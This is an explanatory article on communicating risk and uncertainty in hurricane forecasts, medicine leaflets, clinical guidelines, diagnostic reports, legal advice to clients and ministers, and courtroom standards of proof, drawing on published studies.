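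The cone on a hurricane forecast map can mislead people, because its widening shape looks like a growing storm and its edge looks like the limit of the danger. Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017), in *Effects of Ensemble and Summary Displays on Interpretations of Geospatial Uncertainty Data*, found that people who saw a cone were more likely to think the hurricane would grow than people who saw a bundle of possible tracks. But the tracks also misled people, who expected more damage at a place if one of the lines happened to cross it.

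A line down the middle of the cone can mislead people too. *Misinterpretations of the "Cone of Uncertainty" in Florida during the 2004 Hurricane Season* (Broad et al., 2007) discusses Hurricane Charley, which many people expected to hit Tampa because the line pointed there. It came ashore farther south, near Punta Gorda, which had been inside the cone. The Hurricane Center offers the map with or without the line.

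The centre has added other information about danger to its cone map. Since 2017 the map has shown how far the storm's strong winds currently extend. In August 2024 the centre introduced an experimental version that colours inland areas under hurricane and tropical storm watches and warnings, where the standard map marked only the coast. People who live outside the cone or far from the sea can see when a warning applies to them. The map also carries a notice that the cone doesn't show the storm's size and that dangerous conditions can occur outside it.

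## How do doctors and medicine regulators describe risk and uncertain evidence?

Every medicine licensed in the European Union comes with a leaflet that lists its known side effects. Since 1998 the European Commission has recommended five terms for how often a side effect occurs. Lay readers take these terms to mean far higher risks than the Commission intended.

| Term | Official meaning | Average lay estimate |
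|---|---|---|
| Very common | 10% or more | 60% |
| Common | 1% to under 10% | 59% |
| Uncommon | 0.1% to under 1% | 18% |
| Rare | 0.01% to under 0.1% | 10% |
| Very rare | Under 0.01% | Too few studies |

The lay estimates come from *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021), which pooled studies of health information. The average estimate for "rare" is at least 100 times the official maximum, and individual estimates ranged from 0 to 80%. Readers barely distinguish "common" from "very common".

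As with the intelligence scales, ordinary language may have no words for the smallest risks. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) cites a general practice study in which patients took even "almost never" to mean a 9.9% chance.

### What the words do to patients

Berry, Knapp and Raynor tested the Commission's terms soon after it recommended them. In four studies, reported in *Provision of information about drug side-effects to patients* (2002), they asked more than 750 people to estimate the probability of a side effect described by either a word or a number. The words led to "gross overestimation of risk", and the researchers advised against using them until someone had tested them on patients taking the drugs.

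In *Comparison of two methods of presenting risk information to patients*, Knapp, Raynor and Berry (2004) gave 120 people taking statins a statement about one side effect. Those who read that constipation was "common" estimated its probability at 34.2% on average, compared with 8.1% for those who read the actual figure of 2.5%. For pancreatitis, which had an actual figure of 0.04%, the average estimates were 18% for those who read "rare" and 2.1% for those who read the figure.

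So even patients who could see the number overestimated the risk on average. When the true figure is close to zero, a few very high answers can raise the average well above it. Büchter and colleagues also suggest that some patients may think their own risk is higher than other people's.

Büchter and colleagues pooled ten randomised trials that compared words with numbers for describing how often side effects occur. Average estimates of that frequency were too high by 3 to 54 percentage points when people read words and by 2 to 20 when they read numbers. People who saw numbers were also more willing to take the medicine, by 1.45 points on a six-point scale for "very common" side effects, 0.90 for "common" ones and 0.39 for "rare" ones. A patient might therefore refuse a drug because constipation is "common", but accept it on learning that 2.5% of patients get constipated.

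However, most participants were imagining that they needed the drug, and the trials measured only what they said they would do. Büchter and colleagues doubt that wording alone changes how people take their medicines. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 studies of official leaflets and labels and found none that directly showed fewer medication errors or less harm from drugs.

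One of those studies, a double-blind trial, did measure symptoms. Participants took a placebo after reading about its supposed side effects. Of those who read the standard wording, 54.5% blamed the tablet for symptoms, compared with 39.2% of those who read a version that presented the same risks more positively. Doctors call it a nocebo effect when people feel unwell because they expect to. Overstating a side effect may therefore make it more common.

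### Putting numbers beside the words

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) now asks for both a word and a numerical range. The latest draft of its leaflet template recommends wording such as "Common: may affect up to 1 in 10 people". Printing the range beside the word helped readers of intelligence reports, but the results for medicines are less encouraging.

*Communicating the Risk of Side Effects to Patients* (Knapp, Raynor and colleagues, 2009) reports a study that asked 187 visitors to a cancer website to imagine taking the drug tamoxifen. Some read a word such as "common" for the risk of each side effect, some read a frequency such as "less than 1 in 10 people", and some read both. For two of the four side effects, people who saw only the frequency estimated the risk more accurately than the other two groups. Yang and colleagues describe a later trial with 339 people in which adding the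 word to the number raised risk estimates for every side effect tested, significantly so for four of them. Readers may be influenced by the everyday meaning of "common" even when the number contradicts it.

Webster, Weinman and Rubin surveyed 1,003 adults in England for *How does the side‐effect information in patient information leaflets* (2017), using descriptions that combined a word with a number. When a side effect was described as "common" and might affect up to 1 in 10 people, 45% thought they were likely or very likely to get it. For "uncommon" side effects, 8% did. No group saw only numbers, so the survey can't show how much the words affected these answers.

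The number is also vague, because "up to 1 in 10" gives only the top of the range, and a reader can't tell a 2% risk from a 9% one. In another experiment that Yang and colleagues describe, participants estimated the risk of two of four side effects more accurately from exact frequencies than from ranges. EMA advises against giving both ends of a range, because people in user testing had trouble with "more than 1 in 100 but less than 1 in 10". Where a trial has produced a usable figure, giving that figure, such as "about 25 in 1,000 people", would avoid the problem.

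People find the official words more natural when they choose them than when they read them. In *Risk communication in clinical trials*, Cheung, Wee and Thumboo (2010) gave arthritis patients a frequency and asked which of the five official terms described it. For 1 in 40, 49% chose "common", which is the official term. For 1 in 200, 45% chose "common", although the official term is "uncommon". The limited choice may explain why so many described a small risk with a word that other people take to mean 59%. A regulator who tested the scale only by asking people to choose terms would get a falsely reassuring result.

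There is still a case for keeping words such as "rare". PIF's *Communicating benefits, risks and uncertainties* (2023), a British guide for people who write health information, warns that six in ten people aged 16 to 65 can't understand health information that requires numeracy, and recommends putting a statistic beside such words. Patients mostly want numbers, though. In 10 of the 12 groups that Andreadis and colleagues reviewed, a majority preferred them, either alone or with words. Yet in one survey they cite, only about 35% of obstetricians and gynaecologists said they routinely used numbers when discussing screening tests.

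### What a positive test means

A screening test raises a harder problem, because its accuracy is not the probability that a patient is ill. Suppose that 1% of the people screened have a disease, and that the test detects 80% of cases but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. (These figures are invented.) With percentages, the probability that someone with a positive result is ill is:

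(0.01 × 0.80) ÷ (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.10) = 7.5%

Natural frequencies give the same answer by counting people:

| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive test | 8 | 99 | 107 |
| Negative test | 2 | 891 | 893 |
| **Total** | **10** | **990** | **1,000** |

Of the 107 people who test positive, 8 are ill. Of the 893 who test negative, 2 are ill. The percentages are harder to combine because the 80% is a share of ill people and the 10% is a share of healthy people. A reader has to remember that the healthy group is 99 times as large, a difference the counts already include.

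*Evidencing How Experience and Problem Format Affect Probabilistic Reasoning Through Interaction Analysis* reports two studies of probabilistic reasoning. In the first, 39% of participants answered correctly when the problem used frequencies and 14% when it used probabilities. In the second, where the problem did not match participants' experience, the figures were 9% and 2%. Most people got the answer wrong even with frequencies, so a doctor should state the result ("8 of every 107 people who test positive are ill") instead of leaving patients to calculate it. Frequencies also help doctors. According to *Beyond Fracture Probability*, physicians who often made mistakes with conditional probabilities did much better with natural frequencies.

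Counts become awkward when a patient has several tests. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, a randomised trial, found that odds and likelihood ratios worked better for tests in sequence. In the example, the odds of illness before testing are 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. A positive result is eight times as probable in an ill person as in a healthy one (80% against 10%), so it raises the odds to 8 to 99. A second positive result raises them to 64 to 99, a probability of 39%. This assumes that the two tests' errors are independent. If the same harmless condition triggers both, the second result raises the odds much less.

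### Relative and absolute risk

In 1995, British media reports and letters to doctors warned that a new type of contraceptive pill increased the risk of blood clots by 100%. Many women stopped taking the pill, and Büchter and colleagues report that many unwanted pregnancies and abortions followed. The increase was 0.014 percentage points, or about one extra case for every 7,000 women. Both figures were correct. The 100% figure is a relative risk, which compares one group's risk with another's, and the 0.014 figure is an absolute risk, which shows how many more people are affected.

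Relative figures can exaggerate benefits in the same way. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* gives the example of breast screening, which can be described as cutting breast cancer deaths by 25% or as preventing one death per 1,000 women. Together, these figures imply that deaths fall from 4 per 1,000 women to 3.

*How Should the Impact of Different Presentations of Treatment Effects*, a pilot trial with 770 participants, described the benefit of statins in six ways. Of those who saw the relative reduction in risk, 86% said they would start taking the drug, compared with 60–69% in the other five groups. Yet 51% of all participants preferred the relative reduction and only 4% preferred the absolute one, so readers' preferences are a poor guide to which presentation informs them well. A further statin trial, *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating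 Risk Reduction* (Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues, 2009), suggested that natural frequencies were probably the best choice.

Doctors respond to the wording too. *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well* asked general practitioners to imagine being a 55-year-old woman. When a drug was described as cutting her ten-year risk of cardiovascular death by 50%, 68% said they would take it. When it was described as raising her chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%, only 18% did. The benefit is the same, but the second description also refers to survival instead of death, so the use of a relative figure in the first may not explain the whole difference.

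The evidence from patients and the public is strong. Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025) reviewed 101 studies in *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* and concluded that people think a treatment works better when they see relative differences. The way absolute figures are presented also affects how people judge risk. People worry less about a side effect when they read that a drug adds 3 cases to the usual 10 in 100 than when they compare 10 in 100 with 13 in 100.

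Relative risk is still useful to a doctor. If a drug halves the risk of a stroke in many kinds of patient, the doctor can apply that to each person's starting risk to work out the absolute reduction, which is the figure the patient needs. A 20% risk falls by 10 percentage points, while a 0.2% risk falls by 0.1 percentage points.

### Current guidance on numbers

*Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities* (Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker, 2025) compared 35 international recommendations for patient decision aids with 1,119 research findings. It found strong support for avoiding relative risks and probability words, using the same denominator throughout, and using icon arrays (grids of small figures with the affected people coloured in).

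The same review warns against the "1 in X" format because it makes risks seem larger. Knapp's experiments with 285 visitors to a cancer website seem to support the format. Cancer Research UK's *Confusing leaflets put patients off medication* (2009) reports that people understood "one in five people" better than a percentage or a word. But the format's denominator changes from one risk to the next, so a reader comparing 1 in 25 with 1 in 200 has to remember that the larger number means the smaller risk. The same risks are easy to compare when written as 40 in 1,000 and 5 in 1,000.

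A good statement of risk also names the people it counts and the period it covers. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* recommends "Every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes" over "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%". Of the 198 decision aids examined in *How Inclusive Are Patient Decision Aids for People with Limited Health Literacy?*, 157 mainly used absolute risks and 143 often named the group, but only 68 gave the period.

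### How GRADE puts weak evidence into words

A medicine leaflet can list a side effect as "common" whether the evidence comes from one small study or twenty large ones. The European scale's only label for poor evidence is "not known", which applies when nobody can estimate a side effect's frequency. People who write treatment guidelines need finer distinctions, and many use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation).

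GRADE rates the certainty of the evidence separately for each outcome, such as deaths or pain. Evidence from randomised trials starts at "high" and evidence from observational studies usually starts at "low". Reviewers lower the rating for any of five reasons:

- The studies have a high risk of bias.
- Their results are inconsistent.
- They tested different patients or treatments from those in question.
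- The estimate is imprecise.
- Unfavourable results may have gone unpublished.

They can raise the rating of observational studies, for example when the effect is very large. The final rating determines the wording.

| Certainty | What reviewers think of the estimate | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| High | The true effect is close to it | "reduces" |
| Moderate | The true effect is probably close to it | "probably reduces" |
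| Low | The true effect may be very different | "may reduce" |
| Very low | The true effect is probably very different | "the evidence is very uncertain" |

Suppose several small randomised trials suggest a drug prevents 3 heart attacks for every 100 people who take it, with a plausible range from almost none to 6. Reviewers might lower the rating one level for imprecision and write that the drug "probably reduces heart attacks". If all the participants had also been men under 60, a panel writing a guideline for older women might lower the rating again and write "may reduce".

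In GRADE, "probably" expresses confidence in the evidence, not the probability that the drug will help a particular patient. If a drug prevents heart attacks in 3 of every 100 people who take it, the other 97 get no such benefit, but a patient who reads "this drug probably reduces heart attacks" could conclude that it will probably work for them. US intelligence analysts avoid a similar confusion by stating likelihood and confidence in separate sentences. A doctor could do the same: "About 3 in 100 people avoid a heart attack by taking this drug. The trials were small, so the real figure could be anywhere from almost none to 6."

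It is unclear which version patients understand better. Benda and colleagues found no studies of how to show uncertainty about the size of a treatment's effect, and Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues conclude that communicating uncertainty needs more research.

### Hedging in diagnostic reports

Radiologists and pathologists usually express doubt to other doctors in writing, with phrases such as "suggestive of", "consistent with" and "cannot exclude". Another doctor then has to decide whether to operate. "Consistent with cancer" can mean that the writer thinks the patient has cancer or only that the findings don't rule it out.

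Kong, Barnett and Mosteller (1986), in *How Medical Professionals Evaluate Expressions of Probability*, asked physicians, medical students and other professionals to put percentages on 12 such expressions. The three groups' medians were almost the same. But the medians don't show how much people within each group disagreed, and a patient's treatment depends on how one particular doctor understands the expression.

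Lindley, Gillies and Hassell (2014) found expressions of uncertainty in 35% of 1,500 surgical pathology reports. They then asked 76 physicians how certain a diagnosis was when the report used such phrases, and the answers varied widely. The researchers concluded that unstandardised wording causes miscommunication among pathologists and between pathologists and the doctors who read their reports.

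Some radiologists have proposed scales that assign probabilities to common phrases. On Panicek and Hricak's (2016) scale, "consistent with" means more than 90%, "probable" about 75% and "possible" about 50%. The phrases alone may suit colleagues who read radiology reports every day, but patients who see their own results would need the percentages as well.

Breast radiologists also connect each category to an action. In their reporting system, BI-RADS, "probably benign" means a probability of cancer of no more than 2%, and usually leads to another scan after a few months. "Suspicious" means a probability above 2% but below 95%, and usually leads to a biopsy. A patient can't learn much about the odds from such a wide range, but the referring doctor knows what to do next.

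### Safety-netting

General practitioners often have to act before they are sure of a diagnosis. A child with a fever probably has a minor viral infection, but early meningitis can look the same. Doctors deal with this by **safety-netting**, which means telling the patient what to watch for and when to come back in case the diagnosis is wrong. The British general practitioner Roger Neighbour popularised the idea in the 1980s with three questions for doctors to ask themselves: what they expect to happen if they are right, how they will know if they are wrong, and what they would do then.

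Almond, Mant and Thompson (2009) recommended telling the patient that the diagnosis is uncertain, how long the illness should last, which symptoms to look for and how to get help. A doctor might tell the parent of a feverish child, "I think this is a virus, and she should be better in three days. If she isn't, bring her back. If she becomes hard to wake or gets a rash that doesn't fade under a glass, call an ambulance."

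This makes the doctor's doubt useful to the parent without giving a probability. "Come back if you're worried" is much weaker, because the parent doesn't know what to worry about. The draft EMA template includes a simple version for medicines sold without a prescription, telling patients to see a doctor if they don't feel better after a stated number of days.

Edwards and colleagues (2019) found safety-netting in about two-thirds of 318 video-recorded British consultations. Little direct evidence exists on how often it prevents harm. It works only if the patient remembers the advice, recognises the symptom and can get another appointment, so it can't replace a test that the patient needs today.

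### How patients react to a doctor's doubt

Doctors may hide their doubts for fear of losing the patient's confidence, and some evidence supports this fear. Ogden and colleagues (2002) asked English general practitioners and their patients how various signs of uncertainty would affect patients' confidence. Both groups thought remarks such as "let's see what happens" would do the most damage, and patients expected more damage than doctors did. Neither group minded a doctor looking something up in a book or on a computer.

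The way a doctor expresses doubt can also affect how much people trust the doctor. Bhise and colleagues (2018) gave 71 parents descriptions of a consultation about a sick child. Parents trusted the doctor less, thought the doctor less competent and were less inclined to follow the advice when the doctor said outright that they were not sure of the diagnosis than when the doctor named the most likely diagnosis or listed several possibilities. All three versions conveyed uncertainty, but the last two also showed that the doctor knew what the illness might be.

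Those two studies asked about imagined situations, but Gordon, Joos and Byrne (2000) studied real clinic visits and found that patients tended to be more satisfied when doctors expressed uncertainty. This doesn't show that the uncertainty itself made them more satisfied, since doctors who express it may also explain more and listen better.

Patients' confidence in the doctor is also an incomplete measure of success, because a completely reassured parent may wait too long to bring a sick child back. None of these three studies measured whether patients return when they should, which would be a better test.

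## How do lawyers tell clients their chances?

A client who has to choose between a settlement and a trial needs to know the chance of winning. Suppose a homeowner is suing a builder for $100,000, a trial would cost her $20,000 whether she wins or loses, and the builder offers $50,000 to settle. If she has a 60% chance of winning, a trial is worth $40,000 to her on average (0.6 × $100,000 − $20,000), which is less than the offer. If she has an 80% chance, it is worth $60,000. The two options are equal at 70%, and "probably" could mean a chance above or below that, so a lawyer who says only that she will "probably" win hasn't told her enough to choose.

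Criminal defendants offered a plea bargain need similar predictions, and so do companies planning their taxes. *A Court Would Likely (60-75%) Find* (Fore, 2019) explains that American lawyers also have an ethical duty to give such predictions. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer must explain a matter well enough for the client to make informed decisions, and in litigation that includes explaining the "prospects of success". A lawyer isn't liable for a well-reasoned prediction that turns out wrong. But Fore asks whether a client's decision is informed if the client misunderstood the lawyer's words.

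### "Lawyers, not bookies"

Law students learn to state their predictions in words rather than numbers. Fore found "probably" in 13 legal writing guides, "likely" in seven and "almost certainly" in two. One guide advises students to write that a court will "probably" do something, not that there is a 75% chance of it, because "We're lawyers, not bookies."

Lawyers' other reasons for avoiding numbers are much like those of intelligence analysts, including the worry that a percentage makes a judgment look too precise.

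Fore proposes a probability scale as a compromise.

| Term | Range |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 90–100% |
| Very likely | 75–90% |
| Likely | 60–75% |
| More likely than not | 50–60% |
| Unlikely | 20–50% |
| Very unlikely | 10–20% |
| Almost no chance | 0–10% |

He drew on other professions' scales and on studies of how people understand words for probability. He left out "should" and "good chance" because they can suggest that an outcome is desirable as well as likely. He also recommends including the percentage range in the sentence, as in "It is likely (a 60–75% probability) that a court would find…".

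The weakest term is "unlikely", which covers 30 percentage points. Fore expects readers to take it to mean 20–30%, so a client with a 45% chance might give up a case worth fighting. Even "likely (60–75%)" wouldn't settle the homeowner's decision, because her break-even point of 70% falls inside the range. Fore presents the scale as a starting point and calls for research on how clients interpret such words.

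### Tax opinions

Tax lawyers already have a detailed scale. Some of its grades come from custom and others from regulations. A grade can determine whether a client who underpays owes a penalty, generally 20% of the unpaid tax. The percentages below are estimates Fore collected from four sources.

| Grade | Estimated chance of being upheld | Status or usual legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Will | From "above 80%" to 99.9% | Set by custom |
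| Should | From "above 66.7%" to 80% | Set by custom |
| More likely than not | Above 50% | Usually the minimum for avoiding penalties on tax shelters |
| Substantial authority | About 35–40% | Usually protects against the penalty for a substantial underpayment |
| Realistic possibility of success | About 33% | A former regulatory standard, no longer in force |
| Reasonable basis | From 5% to 30% | Usually protects against that penalty only if the tax return discloses the position |
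| Not frivolous | "Above 10%" (one estimate) | Doesn't protect against that penalty |

"Substantial authority" means that the client would probably lose and have to pay the tax, though usually without the penalty. A client could easily mistake the term for strong support, so the lawyer needs to explain both the chance of winning and what happens if the client loses.

The four sources agree closely on the middle grades but much less on the lowest ones. People also interpret "should" differently. Tax lawyers rank it below "will", but lawyers who write formal opinions for business deals increasingly treat it as equivalent to "would", their strongest term. A client may hear it as a view of what the court ought to do.

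Tax opinions also assume a court that knows all the facts and applies the law correctly, so a "should" opinion of 75% doesn't quite mean a 75% chance of winning before a real judge, who may make a mistake.

### What lawyers tell auditors

Auditors ask a company's lawyers how its lawsuits are likely to end. American lawyers answer under a 1975 American Bar Association policy that is sometimes described as a treaty between the two professions. Under the policy, reprinted in the PCAOB's *AU Section 337C*, lawyers should normally predict the outcome only in "relatively few clear cases", when a loss is either "probable" or "remote". A loss is "probable" only if the client's chance of winning is slight, and "remote" only if the opponent's chance is slight.

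Accountants use "probable" more broadly. *The ABA Statement on Audit Responses* (Wilson, Keller and colleagues, 2020) describes the 1975 accounting standard, which defines it as "likely to occur". A company must deduct a probable loss from its income if it can reasonably estimate the amount. If the loss is only "reasonably possible", the company mentions it in a note to the accounts.

Suppose a company has a 70% chance of losing a lawsuit. An accountant could reasonably call the loss probable, but the lawyer would normally give no prediction, because a 30% chance of winning is more than slight. Under the policy, the auditor can't take the lawyer's silence as a sign that the company will lose.

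Lawyers have good reasons for saying so little. An opponent might present the lawyer's estimate as an admission, and sharing legal advice with an auditor can end the client's right to keep it confidential. Wilson and colleagues, who belong to the association's committee on these letters, believe that the policy has held up well over time, and report that it had not been substantively amended by 2020. The policy protects clients, but it gives auditors no prediction in the uncertain cases, where they might most want one.

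### How British government lawyers rate legal risk

British government lawyers advise ministers on whether a court would find a decision unlawful. They once used whatever terms they liked, including percentages, traffic-light colours and phrases such as "a significant chance of winning". The UK government's *Guidance Note on Legal Risk* (2015) set common percentage bands, so that a "high" chance of losing would not mean 55% to one lawyer and 90% to another. The barrister George Peretz, who was advising the government at the time, writes in *The Policy Exchange Paper on the Attorney General's New Legal Risk Guidelines* (2024) that he found this consistency particularly helpful.

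The Attorney General's Office kept the bands in its *Attorney General's Legal Guidance* (2026), which took effect on 8 September that year. The percentages are the government's chance of losing if someone challenges the decision in court.

| Risk | Chance that a challenge would succeed | Summary for ministers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Below 30% | Strong legal arguments in support |
| Medium low | 30–50% | Good legal arguments |
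| Medium high | 50–70% | Supporting arguments, but more likely to lose than win |
| High | Above 70% | A tenable argument, but significantly more likely to lose |

Lawyers and officials separately rate the chance that anyone will bring a challenge, using the same four bands. They also rate the impact of a challenge from low to high, without percentages. The impact may include financial penalties, delay and damage to the government's reputation, and some of it can occur even if the government wins.

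A lawyer must advise that a decision is unlawful if there is no "tenable" argument for it. An argument is tenable if a government lawyer could put it to a court without breaching professional obligations. The test sets no minimum probability, so an argument with a 5% chance of success might pass. If there is a tenable argument, the lawyer tells the minister that it is "proper and constitutional" to go ahead, even if the risk is high.

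The government's press release, *Attorney General publishes new guidance to support lawyers across government*, goes further and describes a decision as unlawful only when no tenable argument supports it. But a court can reject a tenable argument and rule the decision unlawful. A lawyer who places a decision in the high band expects that ruling if the case reaches court.

Suppose a department wants to cut a small allowance without consulting the people who receive it. Its lawyer thinks the law probably requires consultation and puts the chance that a challenge would succeed at 80%. The department has a tenable argument that the duty to consult doesn't cover small changes. Each person would lose only £30, far less than the cost of going to court, so officials put the chance of a challenge at 10%. If a challenge succeeded, the department would have to repay thousands of people, so the officials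 rate the impact as medium high.

The minister would therefore read that the decision is proper and constitutional, that the government would probably lose a challenge (above 70%), and that a challenge is unlikely (below 30%). The chance of a defeat in court is 0.10 × 0.80, or 8%, but if a court did consider the matter, the chance that it would find the decision unlawful is still 80%. Lawyers have to distinguish the two figures, because a minister who saw only the 8% might think the decision was probably lawful. They must also suggest ways to reduce the risk, which here could mean holding a consultation.

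Conversely, well-funded companies may challenge a big infrastructure project even when they have a weak case, as Jonathan Jones, who headed the Government Legal Department when the 2015 note appeared, points out in *New government, new legal risk guidance* (2026).

### What changed in 2026

The new guidance replaced the *Attorney General's Legal Risk Guidance* (Attorney General's Office, 2024), which had the same bands and test of a tenable argument. The main change is in what lawyers say about high-risk decisions. Under the 2024 version, relying on a merely tenable argument was "a last resort", only after ministers had considered and rejected all other options. It might also be inappropriate if a decision seriously undermined people's fundamental rights, particularly if a court was unlikely to examine it. The 2026 version drops both warnings and adds the words "proper and constitutional".

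In the allowance case, the ratings would have been the same in 2024. But the lawyer would also have told the minister to consider other options first, such as holding a consultation.

The chance of a challenge was already part of the advice in 2024. The new version calls a low chance of challenge "an important factor in the Minister's decision". If a minister wants to proceed without even a tenable argument, lawyers must now inform the Law Officers, the government's senior legal advisers. Previously they had to seek the Law Officers' advice.

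Earlier attorneys general had also changed the emphasis. The Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General's Guidance on Legal Risk* (2022) allowed lawyers to open their advice by saying there was a sufficient legal basis for a decision, and then explain the risk. Jones doubts the 2026 version will change lawyers' daily work much, and thinks its purpose is to make ministers more willing to take risks. He worries about decisions that are 90% likely to be unlawful but no court will ever consider, and hopes ministers won't conclude they can safely ignore the law.

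The framework has no separate rating for how confident lawyers are in the basis for their estimate. A 40% risk looks the same whether it comes from a long line of similar cases or from a guess about a power that nobody has used before. None of the four versions requires lawyers to compare their percentages with what courts later decide, so the guidance provides no way to find out whether the ratings are accurate.

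### How accurate lawyers' predictions are

Some lawyers doubt that a percentage means anything for a single case. Fore quotes the tax lawyer Robert Rothman, who argued that nobody can repeat a case in many independent trials, so "the concept of probability is not very meaningful". Fore replies that a lawyer can always express a subjective judgment as a number or a range. Rothman treats probability as a long-run frequency, while Fore treats it as a degree of belief. But Rothman's objection would also apply to "likely", a word lawyers use freely. And comparing predictions with outcomes across many different cases can show whether lawyers are well calibrated.

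*Insightful or Wishful* (Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues, 2010) compared the predictions of 481 American lawyers with the results of their cases. Each lawyer chose a case due for trial within 6 to 12 months, named the minimum outcome that would count as a win, and gave the probability of achieving it or something better. The lawyers gave an average probability of 64%, and 57% of them succeeded.

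Lawyers who gave probabilities between 46% and 65% were fairly well calibrated. Those who gave 45% or less were too pessimistic, estimating 27% on average but succeeding 48% of the time. Those who gave 86% or more succeeded only 70% of the time, according to UCI News' *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds*. The most confident group succeeded only 22 percentage points more often than the least confident, so the estimates only weakly distinguished cases that would succeed from those that would not. Random errors in the estimates could explain part of this pattern, because the highest estimates would tend to be too high and the lowest too low. They would not explain why the estimates were too high on average.

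The gap was largest for lawyers representing people who were suing. They expected to succeed 65% of the time but succeeded 52%. Lawyers defending civil cases also expected 65% and achieved 63%. Lawyers with more than ten years' experience were no better calibrated than the others. Before some participants gave an estimate, the researchers asked them to list reasons they might fail, but this made no difference to the average, and 18 of them declined to give any.

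These results don't directly measure how well lawyers predict court rulings. Only 31% of the cases went to trial, most of the rest settled, and the lawyers set their own goals. The researchers also lost many participants, often because trials were postponed until after the study ended.

Lawyers may also pick the side they already believe in, as Spamann (2024) notes, which makes it hard to tell whether representing a client causes the optimism. But in experiments, students randomly assigned to one side of a dispute still tended to overestimate the strength of their own case.

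Unlike weather forecasters, lawyers have a stake in the outcome they predict and can influence it. They may also misjudge their own record. When Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues interviewed lawyers after their cases ended, 66% said they had achieved their original goal, but only 57% had. Two-thirds of those who had missed it were pleased with the outcome. A lawyer who remembers a missed goal as a success can't learn much from it, which may be one reason experience didn't help.

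Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues recommend asking someone with no stake in the case, such as a mediator or another lawyer, for a second opinion. They had not tested whether this improves predictions, and they warn that lawyers who badly want to win may dismiss an opinion they don't like. A client can ask for the second opinion directly and ask the lawyer to write down a percentage at the start, so neither has to rely on memory afterwards.

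## How is uncertain evidence put to judges and jurors?

A court has to decide for one side or the other, however much doubt the evidence leaves, whereas a client can weigh her lawyer's 60% estimate against her savings and her tolerance for risk. Courts handle that doubt in two ways. They set a **standard of proof**, which is how probable a claim must be before the court acts on it. They also have expert witnesses state how strong a finding is and leave the conclusion to the judge or jury.

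### Thresholds for acting

A sensible threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose that convicting an innocent person is *k* times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, and that the probability of guilt is *p*. The expected harm is *k*(1 − *p*) from convicting and *p* from acquitting, so a court should convict only if *p* is above *k*/(*k* + 1). The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone thought it better to let ten guilty people go than to convict one innocent person. With *k* at 10, the threshold is 91%, and *Instructions on Reasonable Doubt* notes that theorists have put the criminal standard at about 90% for this reason. In a dispute over money, a mistake against either side is equally bad, so *k* is 1 and the threshold is 50%.

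*Burdens of Proof* (McCauliff, 1982) describes a case in which the US Supreme Court reasoned in much the same way. New York let a family court permanently end parents' rights over their children if the state's case was more probable than not. The Court required stronger proof because parents who wrongly lost the case would lose their child for good, while a child wrongly left in foster care might still be adopted later. The dissenting judges accepted the method but weighed the interests differently.

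The table gives the main American standards, as described in the Congressional Research Service's *Standards of Proof in Federal Criminal Law* (2026). The percentages come from *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016), a survey of 124 judges, nearly all from state trial courts.

| Standard | Typical use | Judges' average |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Stopping or frisking someone | 42% |
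| Probable cause | Arrest or search | 50% |
| Preponderance of the evidence | Most civil cases | 54% |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Ending parents' rights | 73% |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | Criminal conviction | 90% |

Legally, a preponderance of the evidence means any probability above 50%. The judges answered in steps of five points, so their average of 54% is about as close to that as the form allowed. "Probable cause" is a more awkward term, because courts have held that it doesn't require guilt to be probable. The judges disagreed widely about the standards police officers have to meet. The standard deviation of their answers was 22.5 percentage points for reasonable suspicion, compared with 7 for reasonable doubt, so one judge might approve a search of someone's pockets that another would call unlawful.

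Jurors may apply a different civil standard from judges. Simon and Mahan (1971), in *Quantifying Burdens of Proof*, asked the same questions of judges across the United States and 69 people on jury duty in one Illinois county. The median answers for reasonable doubt were close, at 88% for judges and 86% for jurors. For a preponderance of the evidence, the civil standard, they were 54% and 75%. A plaintiff whose case is 65% likely to be true should win, but would lose before a juror who requires 75%. Jurors also varied widely on reasonable doubt, with about a third requiring complete certainty and one in six accepting 50% or less. The juror sample was small, and the data are now very old.

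### Why courts won't name a number

American courts have mostly refused to put a percentage on reasonable doubt. Judge Richard Posner wrote in 1988 that numerical probabilities help in gambling and scientific research but are unlikely to help a jury. The legal scholar Laurence Tribe objected on moral grounds that a jury told to convict at 95% would knowingly accept a measured risk of punishing an innocent person, which he feared would weaken the standard. In McCauliff's survey of federal judges, 21 of the 171 who gave a figure for proof beyond a reasonable doubt put it at 100%, which would acquit nearly everyone if taken literally.

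More than 90% of the judges in Simon and Mahan's survey wanted to keep the existing system and said that jurors understood the instructions. The jurors' answers on the civil standard cast doubt on whether they did. Jurors may also misunderstand a standard that is left undefined. *Instructing Jurors on Reasonable Doubt* cites a study of real jurors in Wyoming, which doesn't define reasonable doubt. Nearly a third of them thought the defendant had to prove his innocence once the state had produced some evidence.

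Stating the standard of proof as a number seems to influence verdicts. In mock trials by Kagehiro and Stanton (1985), changing the standard's legal definition made no difference, but when the standard was given as 51%, 71% or 91%, participants acquitted more often at the higher thresholds. This doesn't show that people can tell an 88% case from a 92% one.

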